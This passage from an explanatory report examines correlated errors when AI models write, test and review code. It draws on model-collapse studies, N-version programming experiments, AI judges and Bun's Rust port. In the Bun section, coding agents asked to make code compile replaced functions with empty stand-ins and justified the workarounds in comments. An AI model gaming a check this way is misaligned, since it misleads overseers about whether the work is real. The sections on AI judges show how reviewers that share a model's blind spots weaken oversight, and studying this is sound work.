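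An imperfect checker also changes which errors remain. Suppose ten of the 40 wrong answers come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it accepts nine of them. It accepts only three of the other 30. The accepted answers are now 82% correct, still a large improvement, but the shared misunderstanding, which is the hardest error to notice, accounts for three-quarters of the remaining errors, up from one quarter.

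Even perfect checking can remove rare or difficult cases from the training data. If half the problems in a set are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, keeping only the correct answers reduces the share of hard problems from half to a tenth. A developer can prevent this by generating more attempts at the hard problems or by sampling the accepted answers evenly between easy and hard problems.

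### Screening a corpus before training

Developers could also try to remove unchecked AI text before training. Myakala and colleagues built a tool that scores a whole corpus on how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences it contains, and how much its predictability varies across several small language models. The tool then measures how far these scores differ from those of text written before generative AI became common.

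The tool ranked test corpora by level of contamination with little loss of accuracy, even when the AI text came from types of model that were new to it. But legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive, so it can look artificial. With a simple threshold, the tool flagged clean text four times as often as intended, and the researchers had to calibrate it separately for each field.

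In a small training test, contamination did not measurably reduce a model's accuracy, so the test could not show that removing AI text would help. Some filtering removed more text than was synthetic, which risked discarding useful human writing. The tests also did not include text from a long chain of models trained on one another's output. Even a perfect detector of AI text would remove accurate pages along with false ones and leave human-written errors in place.

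### What is known about deployed models

None of these studies shows collapse in a deployed model. Newer models have continued to do better on many tests, including several described earlier. These gains are strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless.

The conditions that cause the worst collapse in experiments are also unusual in practice. As Schaeffer and colleagues argue, developers do not delete all human data after each model, and leading companies already have large collections of older text. Two of these researchers also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. But the objection to assuming that all human data is replaced does not depend on the π²/6 result.

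Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible and recovery as nearly impossible. That may be true if a chain of models has lost all access to the original data, but it is much less plausible if a developer can retrain from an archive or the corpus keeps receiving accurate human data.

Higher average scores could hide smaller losses. Developers have increased computing power and the amount of training data at the same time, so a model may improve overall while gaining less than it would have from clean data. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Most tests also contain too few rare facts to show whether models are forgetting them. Schaeffer and colleagues consider declining variety a real problem and expect some rare data to be lost, but they do not know how much or how quickly. Training a model to give answers that people like could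 also make its output less varied, so a decline in variety does not prove collapse.

Researchers could run a more informative test by training the same kind of model on two equally large corpora, one from before generative AI became common and one from recent web pages, and comparing how well the models handle rare facts and unusual writing. They would have to choose facts that have not changed, or the model trained on the older corpus would be at a disadvantage. Repeating the test each year would show whether the difference was growing.

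## Why systems that share a model make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar text can have the same gaps and learn the same falsehoods, and copies of one model share all of them. Errors are *correlated* when systems make them on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 4% of flaws get past both. If 15% get past both, their errors are correlated, and a flaw that one reviewer misses has a 75% chance of getting past the other.

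Two reviewers may misread the billing contract's rounding clause in the same way for three reasons. If they run on the same model, they may share its tendencies in interpreting text. If they run on different models, both may have been trained on web pages that describe the wrong rule. The clause itself may also be confusing, in which case two people who have never met could make the same mistake. Replacing one reviewer with a different model helps if the mistake is specific to one model, but not if the clause would confuse almost anyone.

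### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers studied this problem in human programmers long before AI wrote code. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the versions give. This applies von Neumann's majority vote to software, and like his method, it works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and used 15 conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not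 remove the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If failures were independent, a program that fails on 0.1% of inputs and one that fails on 0.2% would fail together on about two inputs in a million. Across all 27 programs, at least two would fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

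About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to calculate the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one student checked only one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on.

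The students had not copied from each other, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. The experiment covers a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

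### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on the same input in 115 cases, but this happened in 429.

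Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, and the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 158 pairs in which two programs from different agents both failed on some inputs, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

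Voting still helped, but mainly by removing one program's unusual errors, and it did little about the error that many programs shared. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. The average for single programs was high mainly because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, voting would have reduced the average only from 173 to about 136. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would include at least two of those programs 31% of the time, which alone would produce an average of about 131 failures.

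### How much another reviewer adds

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose 10% of flaws are invisible to all of them, perhaps because the reviewers run on one model that misreads a certain kind of contract. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so each must miss one in nine of the remaining flaws. If those remaining misses are independent, all three miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%. Together they catch 89.9% of flaws instead of 99.2%.

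| Reviewers | Flaws missed by all, if independent | Flaws missed by all, if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

The second reviewer helps in both cases, but adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the share of missed flaws below 10%. Someone who knows only that each reviewer catches 80% of flaws cannot tell which column applies.

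Researchers often summarise such overlap with the *effective number of checkers*, the number of independent checkers that would be as informative as a given group. The formula comes from averaging. If N estimates each have an error with variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. An average of M independent estimates has variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives:

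effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent checkers falls from N when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) to one when they always err together (ρ = 1). As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand checkers count as no more than two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to AI agents that trade in prediction markets, where participants bet on answers and the price reflects their combined opinion. The agents had to choose between a true answer and a false one. When copies of the same model answered separately, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents. When the agents ran on different models, the correlation was 0.40, so ten were equivalent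 to about 2.2.

Adding copies of the same model did not make the market more accurate. A market of ten agents, all running on a small Llama model, was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. That difference is within the margin of error. Accuracy stayed about the same as the market grew from five agents to 40.

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to *preference optimisation*, a late stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75, which made a second opinion from another copy less useful. Making the answers more random reduced the correlation, but ten agents were still worth at most 1.7 independent ones before accuracy fell. The correlations could be lower on other tasks, because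 most of the models were small and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which lead many models to the same wrong answer.

The formula can also overstate how well a group of reviewers performs. In the example with invisible flaws, ρ is 0.44, so the formula treats ten reviewers as equivalent to two independent ones. But these ten miss 10% of flaws, while two independent reviewers would miss only 4%. The formula describes how much an average improves, but a reviewing team needs at least one member to notice each flaw, so the share of flaws that nobody can see matters more than the average correlation.

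### Models from different companies

A team could try to avoid shared errors by using a reviewer model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how different such models are, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

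On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is independent.

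Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If every model, when wrong, independently chose the three wrong options 75%, 15% and 10% of the time, two models would give the same answer on 59.5% of the questions both got wrong. The 60% agreement on Helm could therefore arise without any common training if most questions had one wrong option that tempting.

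Forecasts show a similar overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions that had already been settled. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Because the events were in the past, the models could have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were both extremely confident and right. Removing those questions changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had learned.

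These correlations are also high partly because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Three forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, and so would three who shared a false belief. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured error the same way on similar questions. The result does show that consulting all three models would have corrected few of the errors that any one of them made.

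Overlapping training data is a plausible reason that different models make the same mistakes. Suppose that, on average, one in every 1,000 documents is a certain kind of contract. If three developers all train on the same random sample of 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of their models is trained on such a contract. If each developer uses a separate random sample of that size, the chance is only 5%. Companies rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders can seldom trace a shared mistake to a shared document.

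### AI judges and the errors they share

A reviewer will find it harder to recognise an error that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by having nine AI judges decide whether other models' answers were right without seeing a solution.

The researchers measured similarity against the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and complete agreement, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

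All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

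A judge model can accept a related model's wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, even if it doesn't recognise the model or prefer its style. For example, a judge that wrongly rounds half a cent in contracts to the nearest even number will accept every answer that does the same and reject the correct ones. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A team relying on such a judge would reject good work as well as accept bad work.

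### One model as author, tester and reviewer

Teams that use AI for coding may have the same model write the code, write the tests and review the work. Anthropic already uses Claude to both write and review code. A review by the same model can still catch random mistakes, such as a mistyped variable name, but it will probably miss a misinterpretation of the requirement that the model repeats every time.

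A faulty test can agree with faulty code for two reasons. The first is that the test can inherit the code's error, as in the billing example, where the error passed from the code to the manual to the test. A team could prevent this by having the model write the test directly from the contract, without seeing the code or the manual. The second reason is that, even then, the model can misread the contract and make the same mistake in the test as in the function, so the test passes. Starting a new session doesn't prevent this, because it removes the influence of the earlier conversation but leaves the model's tendencies unchanged.

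Checks that share a model can miss the same flaws, which may leave a team overconfident in the changes they approve. Suppose that 5% of changes are flawed, and a check misses 20% of flawed changes but never rejects a sound one. After one pass, the chance that an approved change is flawed falls to about 1%. After a second, independent check, it falls to about 0.2%. If the second check misses exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at about 1%, even though the change has two approvals.

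Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often a model repeats its own programming errors. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages, then combined the programs in majority votes. Votes among five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, while votes among five from a single model achieved 24%. Changing the instructions given to the models made little difference, even when one version asked for an unconventional solution.

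Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure. Most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged. A team might mistake the 16 patterns for 16 unrelated bugs.

The study is only indirect evidence about tests and reviews, because the models in it only wrote programs. Contest problems also state exactly what the program should do. The researchers expect failures to overlap at least as much in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer. That seems likely for misread requirements, although reviewers of ordinary software have clues that a contest problem lacks, such as user complaints.

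Studies disagree on whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that they do on multiple-choice questions. In programming, Nogueira et al. found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones all made. None of the three studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so the direction of the trend is unclear.

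### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Two reviewers can make correlated errors even if they share only the work they review, because some flaws are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and nobody misses them, while each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing each hard one. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all flaws. Even if their misses on hard flaws are independent, both miss 8% of all flaws (half of 40% × 40%), which is twice the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates (20% × 20%).

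In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) use this point to question much of the evidence for shared blind spots. They reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. Once they accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank greatly and sometimes became slightly negative. The objection carries some weight because Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

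A sufficiently flexible baseline can provably explain away any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, a researcher could build the baseline by labeling every question that all models get wrong as hard. The measured excess agreement therefore depends on what the researcher decides to treat as normal.

However, the method can hide real blind spots, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same false rule, they would all fail the questions about that rule, and the method would classify those questions as difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost disappeared, even though those models probably share much of their design and training. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the Helm data cannot settle the question. In the more varied Hugging Face data, models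 clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, which suggests that some agreement comes from shared origins.

In the prediction-market study, which compared models on the same questions, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Questions that are hard for every model raise both figures, so they cannot easily explain the gap. The 0.40 itself could reflect hard questions, shared training data or both.

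A team can measure how many flaws escape review without knowing why they escape. If 10% of flaws get past every reviewer, the figure is the same whether the flaws are hard to catch or the reviewers are similar. Knight and Leveson likewise tested how often programs failed together without first asking why. The team does need to know the cause when it chooses a remedy, because a different model can catch what one model habitually misses, while a flaw that is hard for every model may require a different kind of check.

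Even a careful test may not establish that two programs fail independently when failures are very rare. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached this conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

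### When everyone adopts the better system

If one model is the most accurate reviewer available, each team has a good reason to use it. When many decision-makers rely on the same system, this is called *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that it can leave people worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would, even if the shared system is the best choice for each decision-maker. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold restate the argument and look for ways to make copies fail together less often.

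In a hypothetical example, two companies want to hire the one outstanding applicant in a large pool, and a coin toss decides which chooses first. If each relies on its own interviewers, it has a 50% chance of picking her whenever she is available. One of them hires her 75% of the time, so each company has a 37.5% chance of hiring her.

An algorithm becomes available that ranks the applicant first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If only one company uses it, that company's chance of hiring her rises from 37.5% to 45%. If both use it, one of them hires her only when she ranks in the top two, which happens 72% of the time, so each has a 36% chance. Both are slightly worse off than when they relied on interviewers, but if only one went back to interviewers, its chance would fall to 35%. The algorithm is more accurate than either group of interviewers, but when both companies use it,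 neither has a separate ranking that could catch its mistakes.

A similar choice arises in code review. Suppose a team uses a reviewer that misses 20% of flaws and can add either a second copy of it or a weaker model that misses 25%. If 10% of flaws are invisible to both copies, as in the earlier example, the two copies together miss 11.1%. If the weaker model's misses are independent of the first reviewer's, that pair misses only 5% (20% × 25%). The weaker model is then the better addition, though a team that ranked reviewers by individual accuracy would choose the copy.

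Shared systems can also harm the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 companies chose applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the companies used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants may be unsuited to the job, so the figures do not show how many rejections were mistaken.

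Kim and colleagues, however, cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average. Companies still hire about as many people, and an applicant with many offers is freer to choose the best one. The benefit goes to applicants whom the shared system rates highly.

### When a shared flaw is easier to fix

When many systems share a flaw, more people have a chance to notice it. Suppose 100 companies use the same billing library, and each has a 1% chance per month of noticing a rounding error in it. The chance that at least one of them notices within the first month is 63%. If that company reports the error and the library's developers correct it, one repair can fix all 100 systems. If each company instead had a different flaw in its own code, about one company a month would find its flaw, and each repair would fix only that company's system.

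The coding-agent experiment offers some support for the idea that shared flaws are easier to fix. The 18 programs with the same 419 failures would have required one diagnosis, and one well-chosen test with a long, thin triangle could have exposed many of them. But at 419 failures per million inputs, 200 random tests had only about an 8% chance of triggering the mistake in a given program. Somebody has to find a shared flaw before it becomes easier to fix, and checkers that share the misunderstanding are less likely to find it.

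An update to a shared library can reach every copy, but correcting a model does not change the code it has already written. If a model makes the same mistake in billing functions for 100 companies, the first company to discover it can tell the others what to look for, but each still has to search its own code. Attackers can use the same warning to find the mistake in code that hasn't been fixed.

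## What stops errors from accumulating

A team can keep flaws from building up by letting fewer in, catching more of them in review, repairing them sooner, limiting how far they spread, or using checks that don't all miss the same things. Some of these remedies are more powerful than others. In the earlier calculation, the hurried team could not stop its stock of flaws from growing just by making fewer new mistakes, but the stock would settle at about 1,170 flaws if the team missed 23% of flaws instead of 70%, or repaired 30% of its latent flaws a month instead of 10%.

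### Making mistakes harder to introduce

Some programming languages rule out certain mistakes. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had recurring crashes and memory leaks because its developers had to release memory by hand in the code and sometimes did so too early, twice or never. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved the program from the language Zig to Rust. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

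Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once and finished it in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year.

The agents followed two guides, one on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust and one on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. A mistake in a guide could have spread to all 1,448 files, much as a false fact in a shared input misled whole teams in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Sumner therefore had agents review the guides, and he also read them himself and tried them on three files first.

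When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting each case. For example, when asked to make the code compile, the agents replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours. A change like this lowers the rate of flaws in everything the agents write afterwards.

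The language's protection is incomplete. Where Bun calls libraries written in C or C++, its developers have to mark the code as `unsafe`, and the compiler checks less of it. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines were in `unsafe` blocks. A September release fixed bugs that could make Bun free memory that was still in use.

### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task into very small steps can also reduce errors. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six discs but failed almost every time with more. The paper's own system, MAKER, which divides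 the task into very small steps, completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

The system handles each move separately. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle, describes a method of this kind in which the model is given only the current position of the discs and returns one move and the new position. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the model's past answers made it more error-prone. That can't happen here because the model is never shown them. But a wrong move still leaves the discs in the wrong place, so every step has to be right.

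MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right move with probability p, there is only one tempting wrong move, and the answers are independent, then:

probability of accepting the right move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time has practically no chance of completing a million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the model would succeed in about 34% of attempts, and with a lead of four, in about 99%. A lead of four requires an average of about 4.1 answers per move. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so even a much longer puzzle would need only a slightly larger lead.

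Voting does harm if the model is usually wrong about a step. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of accepting the right move to 16%. A single step like this would cause five out of six attempts to fail, however reliable the other million steps were.

Few real tasks divide so cleanly. In the puzzle, the positions of the discs contain everything the model needs to know, each step has one best move, and a program can tell at once whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, and they use it only to develop their method. An agent writing the billing function first has to find out which contract clause applies and which other programs use the result. Nobody supplies a list of steps, and if an agent writes one that leaves out the rounding clause, voting on every listed step will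 not restore it.

### What Bun's tests caught and missed

An *external check* is a test whose result does not depend on the model that did the work. Bun already had a large test suite when the port began. The tests are written in TypeScript and run the finished program, so they applied to both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 individual checks.

In the first full run, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and after another day and a half the Linux version passed every test. Sumner merged the new code once every platform passed and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

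Two agents also reviewed each change for differences between the Rust code and the Zig original. The reviewers ran on Claude, like the agents that wrote the code, so they may have had some of the same blind spots. However, they could compare the new code with the original and didn't have to rely only on their own judgement.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

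```
assert(insert(file) == expected)         // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)  // Rust
```

The Zig line always runs `insert`, which adds a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Rust removes the whole second line from the version that users receive, so `insert` never ran there and some updates failed. The version Bun's developers use for debugging worked correctly.

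Another fault came from a temporary value that the agents never replaced. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where programs were very unlikely to trigger it.

The first public release of the Rust version came on 20 August. Fifteen days later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for 202 issues. At least 15 of the fixes were for things that had worked before version 1.4.0. For example, Bun was cutting off web requests too early if their time limit was four seconds or less. The number of faults the port introduced is still uncertain, because the notes do not list them separately and version 1.4.0 also added many features.

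Outside users have had good results. Prisma, a database company, had found memory leaks and a connection failure after a machine was paused in the old version of Bun. It tested the Rust version for the same problems and found none. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed that his own copy of Claude Code contained it. This shows that the Rust version was in wide use, but not how many faults remain.

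### A compiler written from scratch

Anthropic's C compiler had no earlier version to match. This is the project with so many changes that Liu and colleagues doubted people had reviewed them all. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write it from scratch. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in costs, they had 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. According to *Link* (2026), the compiler can also compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis.

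Carlini had to build the tests and the feedback system that let the agents work without him. Passing such tests is weaker evidence that a compiler works than compiling large real programs. In a passage from his post, quoted in the link blog *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (2026), he writes that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but still could not compile some programs.

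Compiling Linux is a demanding test of a new compiler, but if the compiled system fails to start, the failure does not show which of its thousands of files was miscompiled. An established compiler can serve as a *reference program* to narrow the search. A developer compiles half of the files with the new compiler and the rest with the established one. If the system starts, the file that the new compiler miscompiles is in the half given to the established one. If only one file among 1,024 is at fault, ten rounds of halving will find it.

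A reference program also saves people from working out every expected answer, since they can investigate wherever the two programs' outputs differ. It cannot reveal an error that both programs share, and many projects have nothing suitable to compare with. For example, a company that has never automated its billing has no existing program with correct rounding to check the new one against.

The finished compiler still had limitations that Carlini could not fix, including the lack of a 16-bit x86 compiler. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *22nd February 2026* (Willison, 2026). He concluded that design and long-term care of software become more important when AI automates coding.

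### Proofs and wrong specifications

A test covers only the cases that somebody included, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a session of h half-hours, the billing contract requires a charge in cents of:

charge(h) = ⌊12.5h + 0.5⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so a half-hour costs 13 cents. An AI system can search for a proof that the billing function returns the amount given by the formula for every h. A small program called a *proof checker* then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The AI system can fail any number of times without harm, because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

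The proof shows only that the function matches the specification. If an AI system writes the specification from the faulty manual, the specification will require half-to-even rounding, and the faulty function will have a valid proof. The Rust compiler has a similar limit. It can prove that ordinary code will not use memory after releasing it, but it accepted the `debug_assert!` line because no rule of Rust requires Bun's list of files to be complete.

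A specification is often much shorter than the program, so a person can check it more carefully. Someone who works out the charge for a half-hour from the contract and compares it with the formula's result will notice if the formula wrongly gives 12. But a correct formula for charges leaves refunds unchecked, and the proof assumes that the meter recorded the right time. Many AI contributions, such as an explanation of why revenue fell, have no usable specification because nobody can write a formula for what makes them good.

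### Human review as a limited resource

People have limited time for review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, monthly output per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests, or 2.09 times the earlier level. The main estimate of AI's own effect is lower, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected the whole company.

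The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, these shares imply that about nine times as many received no human review. After accounting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, which suggests that the amount of work caused the decline.

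AI review could make up for the lost human attention if it catches enough flaws. Suppose a human reviewer who comments catches half of all flaws, one who approves without commenting catches 5%, and the AI reviewer's misses are independent of theirs. The AI reviewer would have to catch about 15% of the flaws in what it reviews to keep the company's detection rate steady, and about 90% to keep the number of flaws that get through steady at the higher volume.

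*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people review AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. The review rate was lowest, at under 30%, for what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use.

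Reviewers do not always focus on the riskiest changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core developers did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI.

These studies count reviews, not the flaws that reviewers caught, so they do not give a detection rate.

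### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures miss many defects.

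The revert rate, like Google's count of reversals, leaves out flaws that nobody notices. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are flawed. Reviewers stop 30, and developers soon notice and reverse ten of the other 20. Later, busier reviewers stop only ten, so 40 flawed changes get through. Because people now read less of the code, they again notice and reverse only ten. The number of reversals is the same, but 30 flaws remain hidden instead of ten.

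By April 2026, AI use had led developers at the company to open an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes per person, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They may have been clearing old faults faster or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, but He and colleagues had no data to distinguish between these explanations.

The company could learn more by having experts thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about 15 hidden flaws under the later practice and five under the earlier one. Unlike the revert rate, this count does not depend on what users notice.

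### Faster repair, including by newer models

AI can also speed up repair. Since the port, Bun's developers have tested the parts of Bun that read code and data files with a *fuzzer*, a program that generates unusual inputs to make software fail. When the fuzzer finds a fault, it passes the details to Claude, which reproduces the problem and proposes a fix for a person to review. By July, about 100 billion runs had led to around 15 fixes. This mostly speeds up the repair of flaws that make a program fail visibly, because a fuzzer easily detects a crash but would not detect a 12-cent charge that should have been 13.

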